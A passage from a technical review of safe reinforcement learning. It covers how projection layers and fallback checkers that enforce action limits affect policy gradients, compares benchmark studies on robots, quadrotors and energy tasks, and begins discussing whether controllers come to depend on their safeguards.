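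Both effects appear in an experiment on a quadrotor in one fixed state, where 50 gradient steps on a trained critic adjusted a single action. Without a safeguard, the action reached the optimum, which happened to be safe. With the safeguard in the environment, the proposed action stopped outside the safe set, and even its projection was not the best action. With the safeguard in the policy, the proposed action made no progress perpendicular to the boundary. In a navigation task, the policy with the safeguard inside it got stuck at a corner, where the active constraints left no gradient.

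Lin and colleagues trained a policy to distribute 150 bicycles among five stations, each with room for 35, and measured the size of the gradient on both sides of an OptLayer. After the layer the gradient was never zero, but before the layer it was mostly close to zero, and the policy learned almost nothing. The comparison is convincing because it shows that the gradient was lost in the projection and not in the critic.

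The same experiments exposed a different fault in some algorithms, which train the critic on executed actions but evaluate its gradient at the raw proposal. Because the critic was trained only on safe actions, its gradient at an unsafe proposal such as (1, 1) is an extrapolation that may point in any direction.

### Where the two arrangements agree

Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements. In each, the policy network proposes an action, the projection maps it to a safe action, and executing that action produces a reward and a new state. The only difference is whether the projection counts as part of the policy or part of the environment, so a given policy network earns the same return either way. Neither arrangement rules out any safe behaviour, because a safe action projects to itself. The theorem does not guarantee that training will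 find the best policy.

For one family of algorithms the agreement goes much further. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains a stochastic policy by making proposals more likely if they turned out better than expected. Its critic v(s) estimates the return from a state and takes no action as input. The measure of "better than expected", called the advantage, is built from terms of the form

r + γv(s′) − v(s),

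where s′ is the next state. Nothing in this expression depends on whether the algorithm records the vehicle's action as +2 or as +0.745. If the algorithm also uses the probability of the original proposal in both cases, every number in the update is the same. Two networks that start with the same parameters then remain identical after every update.

This result does not carry over to deterministic policies trained with a critic q(s, a). The critic takes proposed actions as input in one arrangement and executed actions in the other, including in the targets it learns from, so the updates differ and training can settle on different policies. The proof also does not cover proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), two popular algorithms that modify the basic policy gradient.

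### Keeping the gradient unbiased

The result for A2C relies on using the probability of the original proposal, which needs justification because the system executed a different action. Suppose the vehicle's policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 0.5. About 70% of them exceed the limit, and in each of those cases the vehicle executes exactly +0.745. A distribution with so much probability on a single point has no ordinary density, which the usual policy gradient formula requires.

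Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, proved that the gradient is unbiased if the algorithm evaluates the log-probability at the original proposal and the advantage at the executed action. Their proof first replaces the projection with a smooth approximation that maps different proposals to different actions. The executed action then has a density, equal to the proposal's density times a factor that describes how the approximation stretches space. This factor does not depend on the policy's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient of the log-density. Letting the approximation approach the true projection gives the result.

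The formula contains no derivative of the projection, so A2C needs no differentiable safety layer. Random proposals also reduce the effect of aliasing. In the example, about 30% of proposals fall below the limit and reach the vehicle unchanged. If the return falls by 1 for each additional 1 m/s² in the safe range, the expected gradient for the mean is about −0.3, compared with zero for a deterministic policy that proposes +1. But with a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, almost no proposals would be safe, so the policy would again learn nothing.

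For deterministic policies, Gros and colleagues showed that the correct gradient multiplies the critic's gradient by a matrix M. For linear limits, M is the Jacobian I − nnᵀ from before. For curved limits, M also shrinks the gradient component along the boundary. For example, if the limit is a₁² + a₂² ≤ 1 and the policy proposes (2, 0), the projection executes (1, 0), and M halves any gradient along the circle.

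Leaving M out biases the gradient. Suppose increasing one network parameter raises the vehicle's acceleration in two equally common states. Close to the wall, the limit is active and the critic's value estimate rises with acceleration, with slope +1. On the open road, no limit is active and the slope is −0.5. The true gradients are 0 and −0.5, so the parameter should decrease. Without M, the algorithm adds +1 and −0.5 and increases the parameter, which worsens the vehicle's performance on the open road and changes nothing near the wall.

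Both results extend to safeguards that plan several steps ahead, such as predictive safety filters. The result for stochastic policies then requires that the cost of the rest of the plan does not depend on the policy's parameters.

### Why projection disrupts Q-learning

Q-learning learns a critic and takes the action with the highest estimated return, without a separate policy network. Gros and colleagues point out that projecting this action onto the safe set does not generally give the best safe action. With the two motors, for example, the curvature-weighted filter found a better safe action than the ordinary projection.

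If the data contain only safe actions, the critic can be accurate inside the safe set but wrong outside it. Its highest value may then be an error at an unsafe action, and projecting that action onto the safe set gives a safe but arbitrary action.

One solution is to skip the projection and search only among safe actions for the highest estimated return. If the critic is accurate for those actions, this gives the best safe policy. The algorithm must apply the same restriction when it computes the critic's targets, or falsely high estimates for unsafe actions will distort them. The optimization problem is also harder, since a neural critic can have many local peaks.

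### What a rejection teaches

A checker with a fallback maps far more proposals to the same action than a projection does, because every rejected proposal in a given state triggers the same fallback. If the fallback is to switch both motors off, then (1, 1), (1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.6) all become (0, 0). The projection turned a gradient of (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), whereas a rejection reduces it to zero.

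One filter in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) switches to the action that its safety critic rates safest. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes this kind of fallback as disregarding the task entirely. The return after a switch therefore measures how well the fallback performs and contains almost no information about how the policy should have changed its proposal.

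The executed action also jumps at the boundary. If the policy proposes +0.745, the vehicle accelerates at that rate, but if it proposes +0.75, the vehicle brakes at −2. A deterministic policy that proposes +1 gets no gradient from this jump because the return is constant near +1. A critic network is continuous, so it must approximate the jump with a steep slope, which helps only proposals close to the boundary.

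A stochastic policy can learn from the jump in return at the limit. With a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, lowering the mean by 0.1 moves about 7% of proposals from rejected to accepted. If braking gives 1 unit less return than accelerating at +0.745, this raises the expected return by about 0.07. The signal can be stronger than under a projection, which has no jump. Its direction depends on the fallback, so if braking gave more return than the allowed accelerations near the limit, the jump would push the policy towards rejected proposals.

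Penalizing each rejection, as Hung and colleagues' resampling method ARAM does, ensures that the jump has the right sign. But a fixed penalty lowers the value of all unsafe proposals equally, so the critic remains flat across them. The policy learns that +2 and +1 are both bad, but not that +1 is closer to being acceptable.

The penalty has to grow with some distance to give the learner a direction. The distance to the fallback action is always available, but penalizing it pulls the vehicle's policy towards full braking rather than towards the nearest safe action. An alternative is to find the vehicle's limit with a few more queries to the checker and penalize the amount by which the proposed action exceeds it, while the system still executes the fallback. This search takes many more queries when the action has many components.

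### Charging for the correction

For a safeguard in the environment, the most common repair is an intervention penalty. If u is the proposal and a the executed action, the learner receives

r − w‖u − a‖²

in place of the reward r, where w is a weight. For the proposal (1, 1), the penalty is 0.5w, and its gradient pushes the proposal by −(w, w), straight back towards (0.5, 0.5). This is exactly the direction that aliasing had removed. The critic also adds up future penalties, so the policy learns to avoid actions that will lead to corrections later.

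Markgraf and colleagues note that the penalty changes the goal of training. How much this matters depends on the policy's precision. A deterministic policy that could represent the best safe actions exactly would lose nothing, because it could propose those actions itself and never be penalized. A noisy policy is penalized whenever noise pushes a proposal past the limit. Suppose the vehicle's best acceleration is at the limit, +0.745, and the proposals have a standard deviation of 0.5. With the mean at the limit, the penalty averages 0.125w per step. Lowering the mean by 0.5 cuts the penalty by 85%, so a large w trains the policy to stay away from a boundary where it should operate.

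When the safeguard is part of the policy, researchers add the squared distance c‖u − a‖² directly to the policy's loss. The gradient of this term points back to the boundary and bypasses the critic. A reward penalty doesn't work here because its gradient would still have to pass through the deficient Jacobian. Walter and colleagues use the loss term to repair their projection safeguard and recommend a coefficient c that is small relative to the task loss but large enough to have an effect.

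The squared-distance loss has two weaknesses. It penalizes only the present correction, whereas a reward penalty also accounts for later ones. It also moves the proposal only as far as the boundary. The push is proportional to the remaining distance, so if each update removes a tenth of that distance, 44 updates reduce it to less than 1% of its original value, but no number of updates moves the proposal across the boundary. The projection also removes any part of the task gradient that points inwards. This is a problem only if the best safe action is in the interior rather than on the boundary.

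Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic to overcome both weaknesses. This separate network takes the raw proposal as input and estimates the discounted sum of all future penalties w‖u − a‖². The policy then follows the task critic's gradient, which passes through the projection, and the penalty critic's gradient, which bypasses it.

In the vehicle example, accelerating at +0.745 m/s² is safe, so the squared-distance loss is zero. But one second later, only full braking is safe. If the policy then proposes coasting, the safeguard has to change the action by 2 m/s², which gives a penalty of 4w. If the vehicle had coasted in the first second, it would be 6 m from the wall at 4 m/s, where the highest safe acceleration is about −0.88 m/s², and the penalty for coasting again would be only 0.77w. The penalty critic can learn this difference and move the first proposal into the interior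 of the safe set.

The penalty critic has the same bias as an intervention penalty, and it adds another network that must learn well. Markgraf and colleagues found that it trained stably on the quadrotor only with the higher weights they tried, but converged best with a low weight in the navigation task. For A2C, the penalty critic and the intervention penalty are equivalent, by the same argument as before.

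### Changing the derivative

Another group of repairs keeps the task's objective and alters what the backward pass computes. The most direct one pretends that the safeguard's Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the critic's gradient at the executed action reaches the policy unchanged. A less drastic one uses a softer projection for training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, let the training version violate the limits at a price. It minimizes

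½‖a − u‖² + (κ/2) × (sum of squared violations),

where κ sets the price. With a single active limit, this map multiplies the gradient at right angles to the boundary by 1/(1 + κ) instead of by zero. The exact QP still chooses the action that the robots execute.

For the two motors and the proposal (1, 1), the three derivatives turn the critic's gradient into the following updates:

| Derivative | Both should use more: (1, 1) | The first should use more: (1, 0) | Both should use less: (−1, −1) |
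|---|---|---|---|
| Exact projection | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Soft projection, κ = 4 | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, −0.4) | (−0.2, −0.2) |
| Identity | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both repairs let the policy learn to use less power, as the last column shows. The drawback appears in the first column, where the identity pushes the proposal further out even though the executed action stays at (0.5, 0.5). Only the end of the action range stops this drift. Using the identity is also the same as leaving out the matrix M, so it has the bias that Gros and colleagues identified.

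The soft projection has a milder version of this bias. With κ = 4, its output is (0.6, 0.6), which exceeds the power limit, so the gradient comes from a slightly different safeguard than the real one. A larger κ brings the two safeguards closer but weakens the training signal. Li and colleagues change κ on a schedule during training so that the remaining violation gradually shrinks.

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against replacing the projection's Jacobian with the identity. Cinun and Hu trained a four-legged robot to navigate with a safeguard that combines all its safety conditions into one linear constraint, and differentiated through the exact solution. When they used the identity instead, the success rate in a test environment that differed strongly from the training environment fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. The robot's command has three components, and one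 constraint removes at most one direction, so the exact Jacobian still passed on most of the gradient. The identity might compare better when several constraints are active at once and the exact Jacobian removes the whole gradient.

The ray mask weakens the gradient without eliminating it, so it needs no false derivative. If the safe set and the full range are concentric balls with radii of 1 and 4, the mask divides the gradient along the ray by four. The hyperbolic version weakens the gradient more for proposals far outside the safe set. For the vehicle, the derivative of this version is about 0.33 at +1 and 0.09 at +2.

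These gradients are correct for the masked policy, which can still take every safe action. Attempts to strengthen the signal introduce the bias. For example, adding a squared-distance loss to a ray mask pulls even safe proposals towards the centre, because the mask moves safe proposals too.

Walter and colleagues also tried the identity with the ray mask and called this passthrough. They point out that the gradient keeps the right direction if the action with the highest reward is safe. If that action is unsafe, training converges to the point where the line from the centre to the action crosses the safe set's boundary. Suppose the motors' safe set has its centre at (0.25, 0.25) and the return falls with the squared distance from (1, 0.5). Passthrough then converges to (0.625, 0.375), while the best safe action is (0.75, 0.25).

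Each method was tested in ten training runs on each of three tasks. With the plain ray mask, every run converged. With passthrough, two runs failed to converge on the pendulum, one on the quadrotor and two on an energy system. With projection, two runs failed, both on the pendulum, whose action has a single component. The squared-distance loss reduced projection's failures to one, but one pendulum run also failed without any safeguard, so these counts are too small to rank the repairs.

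### Learning from safe targets

The policy can also learn without any gradient through the safeguard if the algorithm gives it a safe action to imitate. Lin and colleagues construct this target with the Frank–Wolfe method, which improves a solution step by step without leaving the allowed set. For each state, their algorithm:

1. projects the policy's proposal onto the safe set,
2. computes the critic's gradient at the projected action,
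3. finds the safe action that lies furthest in the direction of that gradient,
4. sets the target a small fraction of the way from the projected action to that one, and
5. adjusts the network so that its proposal moves closer to the target.

Suppose the policy proposes (1, 1) for the two motors, neither motor can receive negative power, and the fraction is 0.1. If the critic's gradient is (−1, −1), the furthest safe action is (0, 0), so the target is (0.45, 0.45). The policy learns both to respect the limit and to use less power, which it could not learn through the projection's Jacobian. If the gradient is (1, 0), the furthest safe action is (1, 0) and the target is (0.55, 0.45).

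Without constraints, this update is the same as that of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for deterministic policies, but adding constraints means it no longer follows the gradient of the return. The third step uses a straight-line approximation of the critic across the whole safe set, so it can select a distant corner even if the return peaks nearby. Lin and colleagues proved that, with a finite number of states, exact values and suitable step sizes, the policy never gets worse and the possible improvement, as measured by this approximation, shrinks to zero. The proof does not cover neural networks.

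Executed actions can also serve as training targets. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, argue that aliasing leads actor-critic methods to overvalue unsafe proposals, because the filter corrects those proposals before they are executed. For the vehicle, such a critic rates a proposal of +2 as highly as one of +0.745. They therefore use implicit Q-learning, which is designed to learn from a fixed dataset. Its critics evaluate only actions that the system executed, and the policy imitates those actions, giving more weight to the ones that did better than expected. If the filter turned (1, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), the policy learns from (0.5, 0.5), and no gradient passes through the QP.

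This works with any safeguard that reports the executed action, including a black-box checker with a fallback. It biases the policy towards what the safeguard already does. If the fallback is full braking, the data will contain a lot of full braking, and only the weights can shift the policy towards imitating something else. The filter also keeps most near-collision states out of the data, so Gadipudi and colleagues generate such states artificially and train the policy on the filter's outputs for them.

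Imitation of this kind also needs a convex safe set, because a network trained to minimize squared error learns the weighted average of its targets. Any average of safe actions is safe for the two motors, but an average can be unsafe for the car with an obstacle straight ahead. Equally weighted examples of steering to −0.2 and +0.2 teach the network to steer to 0, directly into the obstacle.

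## Which approach trains better controllers in experiments?

No approach consistently produces better controllers. With deterministic policies, plain training through a projection often produces worse controllers than treating the projection as part of the environment, but adding a loss term usually eliminates the difference. There is much less evidence about black-box checkers, because few experiments compare training with one to training with a differentiable layer.

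### The OptLayer robot arm

In 2017, Pham and colleagues trained a simulated six-joint UR5 arm to bring its gripper to a target without touching a floating obstacle. Each episode lasted up to 100 steps of a tenth of a second. At every step, the arm lost 10 points per metre between its gripper and the target, and gained 10 points if the gripper was within 5 cm. A collision took away 100 points and ended the episode. The researchers recorded how many episodes the arm needed before its reward averaged 700, which requires the gripper to spend at least 70 of the 100 steps near the target.

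Their algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), trains a stochastic policy and limits how far each update can change it. They combined it with four update rules:

| Update rule | Action the arm executes | Action the network learns from | Episodes to reach 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Proposal | Proposal | 5,350 |
| Learn from proposals | Correction | Proposal | 4,950 |
| Learn from corrections | Correction | Correction | Never (7,000 run) |
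| Learn from both | Correction | Proposal with an intervention penalty, then correction | 3,250 |

The three rules that used the layer had no collisions. The unconstrained arm learned to reach the target but not to avoid the obstacle reliably.

Learning from proposals took fewer episodes than unconstrained training (4,950 against 5,350) but slightly more time steps (495,000 against about 471,000), because its episodes ran to full length while collisions shortened the unconstrained ones to an average of 88 steps. Learning from both took only about 325,000 steps. That rule adds a penalty and a second update, and Pham and colleagues did not test the penalty alone, so it is unclear from the experiment which of the two produced the gain.

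Learning from corrections alone failed completely. TRPO compares the probability of each recorded action under the new and old policies. This comparison assumes the old policy drew the action. Pham and colleagues believe the corrections were initially too far from the policy's proposed actions to represent the policy.

Suppose the policy for the vehicle approaching the wall has a mean acceleration of +2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The executed acceleration, +0.745, is more than six standard deviations from the mean. Lowering the mean by just 0.02 nearly doubles the probability density at that action, but changes the density one standard deviation from the mean by only about 10%. A few corrected actions can therefore dominate an update. This failure is also consistent with the result of Gros and colleagues, whose unbiased gradient uses the probability of the originally proposed action.

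Corrections can still be useful targets in other kinds of training. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) fits a policy to projected actions on a fixed dataset, without such a probability ratio. It proves that, with a suitable schedule, the policy comes to satisfy the limits in the states it trained on.

None of the four OptLayer rules passes a gradient through the layer. TRPO treats the recorded action as data, so it doesn't require the layer's derivative, and Pham and colleagues left training through the layer to future work. Later papers often use the name OptLayer for training through the layer. Hung and colleagues, for example, list OptLayer among the methods that have the zero-gradient problem. Markgraf and colleagues cite the 2017 OptLayer paper as an earlier report of convergence problems when training deterministic policies through a projection.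 But Pham and colleagues used a stochastic policy, and their one failure had a different cause.

The policy that learned from both kinds of action also worked on a physical UR5. It reached a target behind a balloon without knocking the balloon over, and it followed a target that a toy train carried around the balloon, a task it had not practised. Pham and colleagues then trained the physical arm from scratch on a simpler task, with a fixed target and a cake as the obstacle. The arm never hit the cake in six hours of training. This result is good evidence that the layer can protect real hardware during learning, but the experiment did not compare training rules.

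### Thirteen algorithms with known limits

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 algorithms on four simulated robots, ranging from a two-joint arm to two-legged runners with six joints. The limits capped quantities such as total motor power or the sum of squared torques, and the safeguard had access to their formulas. Each combination of algorithm and limit had ten training runs.

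Most of the algorithms were versions of TD3, and the others were versions of SAC. TD3 is a more stable variant of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates.

Several earlier papers, including Lin and colleagues' work on the zero-gradient problem, used a baseline that trains the critic on projected actions but follows the critic's gradient at the raw proposal. On a walking robot with limits on both power and torque, this baseline scored 856, while TD3 with the safeguard in the environment scored 3,959. Beating this baseline is therefore not strong evidence for a new method.

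Kasaura and colleagues tested training through the layer on three of the larger robots' limits. It was too slow at the usual batch size, so they ran every method with batches of only 16 states. The table gives mean rewards and standard errors for some of the TD3 versions:

| Method | HalfCheetah (six joints) | Hopper (three joints) | Walker (six joints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard in the environment | 5,826 ± 366 | 3,193 ± 61 | 3,409 ± 267 |
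| The same, with a penalty | 6,787 ± 378 | 3,247 ± 62 | 3,767 ± 246 |
| Gradient through the layer | 7,053 ± 239 | 3,154 ± 122 | 2,837 ± 431 |
| The same, with a penalty | 7,306 ± 362 | 3,290 ± 33 | 3,292 ± 506 |
| Radial squashing | 7,387 ± 204 | 3,221 ± 51 | 4,013 ± 137 |

On HalfCheetah without penalties, the layer did clearly better than the environment version. With penalties, the difference was about one standard error. On Walker the environment version did better, again by little more than the uncertainty. Kasaura and colleagues conclude that the layer was not significantly better than the simple approach with a penalty. Radial squashing, which shrinks actions towards a centre much as the hyperbolic ray mask does, was at least as good as the layer on HalfCheetah and better on Walker.

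Results on the two-joint arm offer some evidence that the zero-gradient problem need not ruin training. One limit allowed only a disc of actions covering about 4% of the full range, so a policy that had not yet adapted would violate it most of the time. Training through the layer still scored 19.1, compared with 17.8 for the plain environment version and 19.7 for the version with a penalty. A disc has no corners, so projecting onto it always leaves a gradient in one of the two directions.

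In the same benchmark, Lin and colleagues' Frank–Wolfe method was the strongest TD3 variant on most of the two-joint arm's limits. But on HalfCheetah, at the normal batch size, it scored 6,213, compared with 8,475 for the environment version with a penalty.

The layer also has two practical problems. The software could not express four of the 12 limits in the required form, so the layer has no score for them. Kasaura and colleagues also note that combining a projection layer with SAC may not be feasible, because SAC needs the probability density of the executed action and a projection can map a whole region of actions to one point. This matters because SAC with the safeguard in the environment was among the top three methods under most limits. With a penalty and the normal batch size, it scored 9,973 on HalfCheetah.

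The scores come from the best policy found during each run, not the last one. They therefore show what a method can reach if someone saves and tests policies during training, but they do not reflect any later collapse.

### Plain and repaired training on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate where the safeguard sits. The projection was the same in both arrangements, and they trained TD3 and A2C on four tasks, with seven training runs each:

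- balancing a pendulum
- stabilizing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane
- steering a point mass to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of them in the way
- running a household's battery and heat pump to keep the temperature comfortable and the electricity bill low

They tried four weights for each penalty or additional loss. The table shows TD3's mean return, with the best weight for each repaired version. Values closer to zero are better.

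| Task | Environment, plain | Environment, with penalty | Layer, plain | Layer, with distance loss | Layer, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Household energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Plain training through the layer was clearly worse on three tasks, mainly because several runs never converged. The exception was the pendulum, presumably because its trained policy rarely proposed unsafe actions. The pendulum's action has only one component, so an active constraint removes the whole gradient, but this matters less when the constraint is rarely active.

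This conclusion is less favorable to the plain layer than that of Kasaura and colleagues. Differences in the tasks' constraints may explain some of the gap. HalfCheetah's power limit removes only one of the gradient's six directions, whereas two active constraints are enough to remove the whole gradient in the quadrotor or navigation task.

Both repairs improved training through the layer on all four tasks. In statistical tests, at least one of them always matched or beat the environment version with a penalty. The comparison slightly favours the layer, because it had eight settings (two repairs with four weights each) and the environment version had four. However, the environment penalty made the pendulum and household energy results worse at every weight, and the repaired layer had better average returns than the unpenalized environment version on those tasks.

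Which repair worked better depended on how closely the safety and performance goals aligned. The penalty critic, which can move proposed actions into the interior of the safe action set, did better on both balancing tasks and on household energy. In the balancing tasks, the safe region surrounds the state the controller is trying to reach, so the best action is often well inside that set. The distance loss, which stops at the boundary, did better in the navigation task, where the shortest path passes close to obstacles and the best safe action is therefore usually on the boundary.

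With A2C, the two arrangements gave identical results, as the theory predicts. But switching from TD3 to A2C sometimes affected results more than any change to the safeguard. Plain A2C scored −19.5 in the navigation task, better than every version of TD3, but −177 on the pendulum, far worse than any of them.

Repairs had equally uneven effects with A2C. On the pendulum, applying the distance loss to the policy mean brought the return to between −7.1 and −8.0 at all four weights, while a reward penalty gave returns from −24.6 to −156. In the navigation task, every repair made A2C worse. A penalty that helps one controller can therefore harm another, even with the same algorithm and projection.

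Markgraf and colleagues tuned the algorithms' other settings without a safeguard and used the same values in all later runs. This avoids deliberately favouring one approach, but a learning rate that suits an unprotected policy may be wrong once a safeguard weakens or removes part of the policy's gradient.

### When gradients also pass through the simulator

Walter and colleagues trained policies by differentiating through both the safeguard and the simulated physics. Their main algorithm, short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), does this over a fixed number of steps and uses a critic to estimate the remaining return. For comparison, they trained SAC and PPO with the safeguard as part of the environment.

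The table shows the mean returns over ten runs, leaving out runs that did not converge. Again, values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Algorithm | No safeguard | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
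| Household energy | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
| | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |

Leaving out failed runs makes some methods look more dependable than they were. The result of −8 for SHAC with projection on the pendulum task covers only eight of the ten runs, because the other two stalled. PPO's result of −2,293 on the energy task excludes three failed runs.

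On the quadrotor, SHAC performed much better than SAC without a safeguard. With projection, the two performed about equally, although SHAC converged in less than half as many simulated steps. The best action in balancing tasks is usually safe, so training suffers when projection removes the gradient that points back into the safe set. The ray mask keeps some gradient in every direction and preserved more of SHAC's lead. Adding a distance loss to projection restored performance to about that of training without a safeguard. The best quadrotor results came from a hyperbolic ray mask with the same loss.

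PPO improved greatly on both balancing tasks when it trained with a safeguard. Walter and colleagues explain that safety and reward are closely related in these tasks, so the safeguard guides exploration towards useful states. By contrast, SAC with a safeguard reached nearly optimal performance on the pendulum by the first evaluation and then diverged.

The ranking reversed on the energy task. Walter and colleagues attribute SHAC's poor result to noise in the environment, which probably makes the simulation's derivatives less meaningful. SHAC's critic may also approximate the true rewards poorly. PPO doesn't differentiate the simulation, and it benefited from the many simulated steps available.

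Both safeguards improved SHAC on the energy task, and the ray mask reduced its losses by a factor of about 13. Walter and colleagues suggest that weaker gradients made training more stable. If so, a lower learning rate might have helped SHAC without any safeguard, but they did not test this. The ray mask ruined PPO's performance, and projection ruined SAC's. Because the effects were so large and varied so much by algorithm, these results are better evidence of how each algorithm reacts to a changed gradient than of which safeguard is better.

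The comparison between SHAC and the other algorithms also changes the algorithm, the use of simulator gradients and the position of the safeguard all at once, so comparing safeguards within SHAC is more informative. One such test compared two ways of finding the ray mask's centre. Fitting a zonotope gives a smooth mask that alters every action, while extending the projection line leaves safe proposals unchanged. The smooth version did better on the quadrotor (−251 against −432) and on the energy task (−8,793 against −79,594). Walter and colleagues conclude that smoothness seems to matter more than intervening rarely for this kind of training.

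### Resampling against projection

The most relevant test of a yes-or-no checker is Hung and colleagues' evaluation of ARAM, which draws another action when the checker rejects one. It covered five simulated robot tasks, packet routing in a communication network and two versions of a bicycle-sharing problem, with five training runs each. The competitors were:

- Kasaura and colleagues' TD3 and SAC versions with a projection in the environment and a penalty
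- Lin and colleagues' Frank–Wolfe method
- FlowPG, which first trains a network to map simple random inputs to allowed actions, then passes gradients through that map

Hung and colleagues report that ARAM consistently earned the most reward for a given number of environment steps. They also drew 100 actions from each trained policy at every step of an episode and counted how many were allowed:

| Task | TD3 with projection | SAC with projection | Frank–Wolfe | FlowPG | ARAM |
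|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 97% | 40% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| HalfCheetah | 35% | 78% | 97% | 78% | 78% |
| Ant (eight joints) | 41% | 29% | 99% | 83% | 100% |
| Packet routing | 0% | 4% | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| Bicycles, five stations | 13% | 31% | 84% | 68% | 77% |

These rates are for raw proposals, not executed actions. In testing, every method, including ARAM, used a projection to correct any proposals that were still forbidden. A rate of 0% therefore means the policy needed constant correction, not that it overloaded the network.

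ARAM learned to propose allowed actions much more often than the projection methods in most tasks, but Frank–Wolfe did even better on several of them. The bicycle result is encouraging for resampling because the total had to stay within five bicycles of 150, a narrow target that random draws usually miss.

The projection methods also earned little reward in the routing and bicycle tasks. Hung and colleagues explain that projection does not lead directly to the best allocations. ARAM kept its lead when they enlarged the routing problem to 20 action components.

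Several features of ARAM could explain its higher returns. Besides resampling, it learns a policy for a range of penalty weights and stores earlier versions of its critic to make better use of data. When Hung and colleagues fixed the penalty weight, no single setting achieved both high reward and a high rate of allowed actions, so the advantage does not come from the checker alone.

The ranking may also depend on the experimental setup. ARAM's average return on HalfCheetah was 8,380. Kasaura and colleagues, who list the same power limit for that robot, reached 9,973 with a version of SAC that uses projection and a penalty. They scored the best policy from each run, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason for caution about ARAM's lead.

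Hung and colleagues also added a projection to FOCOPS, a method that constrains the expected long-run cost, and compared it with ARAM. ARAM had higher average returns on all eight tasks, including 5,000 against 3,060 on Ant. This supports training specifically for limits on individual actions. It doesn't settle whether a checker or a differentiable safety layer trains better controllers, because none of the methods compared with ARAM passes a gradient through a projection.

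### Switching against differentiable layers

None of these five studies compares training a controller with a checker that switches to a fallback against training one through a differentiable layer. Results for a projection in the environment can't substitute for that comparison, because a projection and a fallback execute different actions and so produce different training data.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) comes closer, because its baselines include both a Simplex switch and a projection with a control barrier function. Its tasks include balancing a pole on a cart, in simulation and on real hardware, and controlling blood glucose with insulin. But it uses the projection as a filter at run time, so comparing the two baselines tests switching against correcting and does not isolate the benefit of passing gradients through the correction.

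*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training with a sufficiently permissive filter eventually performs as well as training directly under hard safety constraints. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safety tasks, approximate filters greatly reduced violations, and performance matched or exceeded that of constrained training methods. The proof does not cover filters that reject many safe actions. Permissiveness could therefore confound any comparison between a checker and a layer, because the two may accept different actions even when they enforce the same limit.

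Most of the tasks are small, so it is hard to predict results on larger systems. Markgraf et al. and Walter et al. used actions with one or two components. When an action has more components, a single active constraint removes a smaller share of the gradient, which should help a differentiable layer. But larger machines also tend to have more limits, and several may be active at once.

All five studies also gave the safeguard explicit formulas for its limits. None tested limits that exist only as a program, where a checker has its clearest advantage, so the studies can't show how much performance a designer would lose by replacing such a program with a learned, differentiable approximation.

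A direct test would compare a switching safeguard and a differentiable layer under the same safe action set and learning algorithm, with equal effort spent tuning their penalties. It would also need to include several fallback controllers, because a cautious fallback could make switching look worse than it is.

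## Does a controller trained with a safeguard come to depend on it?

A controller trained with a safeguard often comes to depend on it, so that it breaks limits or fails at its task when the safeguard is gone. The consequences depend on when the safeguard runs:

- If engineers add the safeguard only at deployment, the controller has never experienced its corrections and may perform badly with them.
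- If the same safeguard runs during training and deployment, the controller keeps working under the conditions it learned in. Dependence then does no harm while the safeguard works.
- If the safeguard runs during training but engineers then remove it, a dependent controller can fail.

The vehicle approaching the wall shows how dependence arises. Suppose its policy always proposes +2. The vehicle stops at the wall with the projection but hits it at about 7.5 m/s without it. Because of action aliasing, a policy that proposed the executed actions itself would earn exactly the same reward during training, so training doesn't favor that policy unless it includes an intervention penalty.

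Missing training data is a second cause of dependence. A good safeguard keeps the system out of near-collision states, so the policy never learns how to recover from them.

Gadipudi and colleagues used SAC and a control barrier function filter to train three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles. With the filter removed, 98.3% of episodes had a collision, yet every robot reached its goal. The policy had learned the task but relied on the filter to avoid collisions. Implicit Q-learning, which learns only from executed actions, reduced the collision rate to 8%. But both policies had collisions in every episode when run with 16 robots, because the training data contained no crowded near-collisions.

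### A test of 880 controllers

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers on three tasks to study this dependence. One task was to keep a pendulum upright. The other two were to dock one spacecraft with another, in two dimensions and in three. The docking spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 m away and had to come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s. In the docking tasks, the safeguard enforced a speed limit that fell with distance, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m, so a spacecraft could obey the limit and still arrive too fast to dock.

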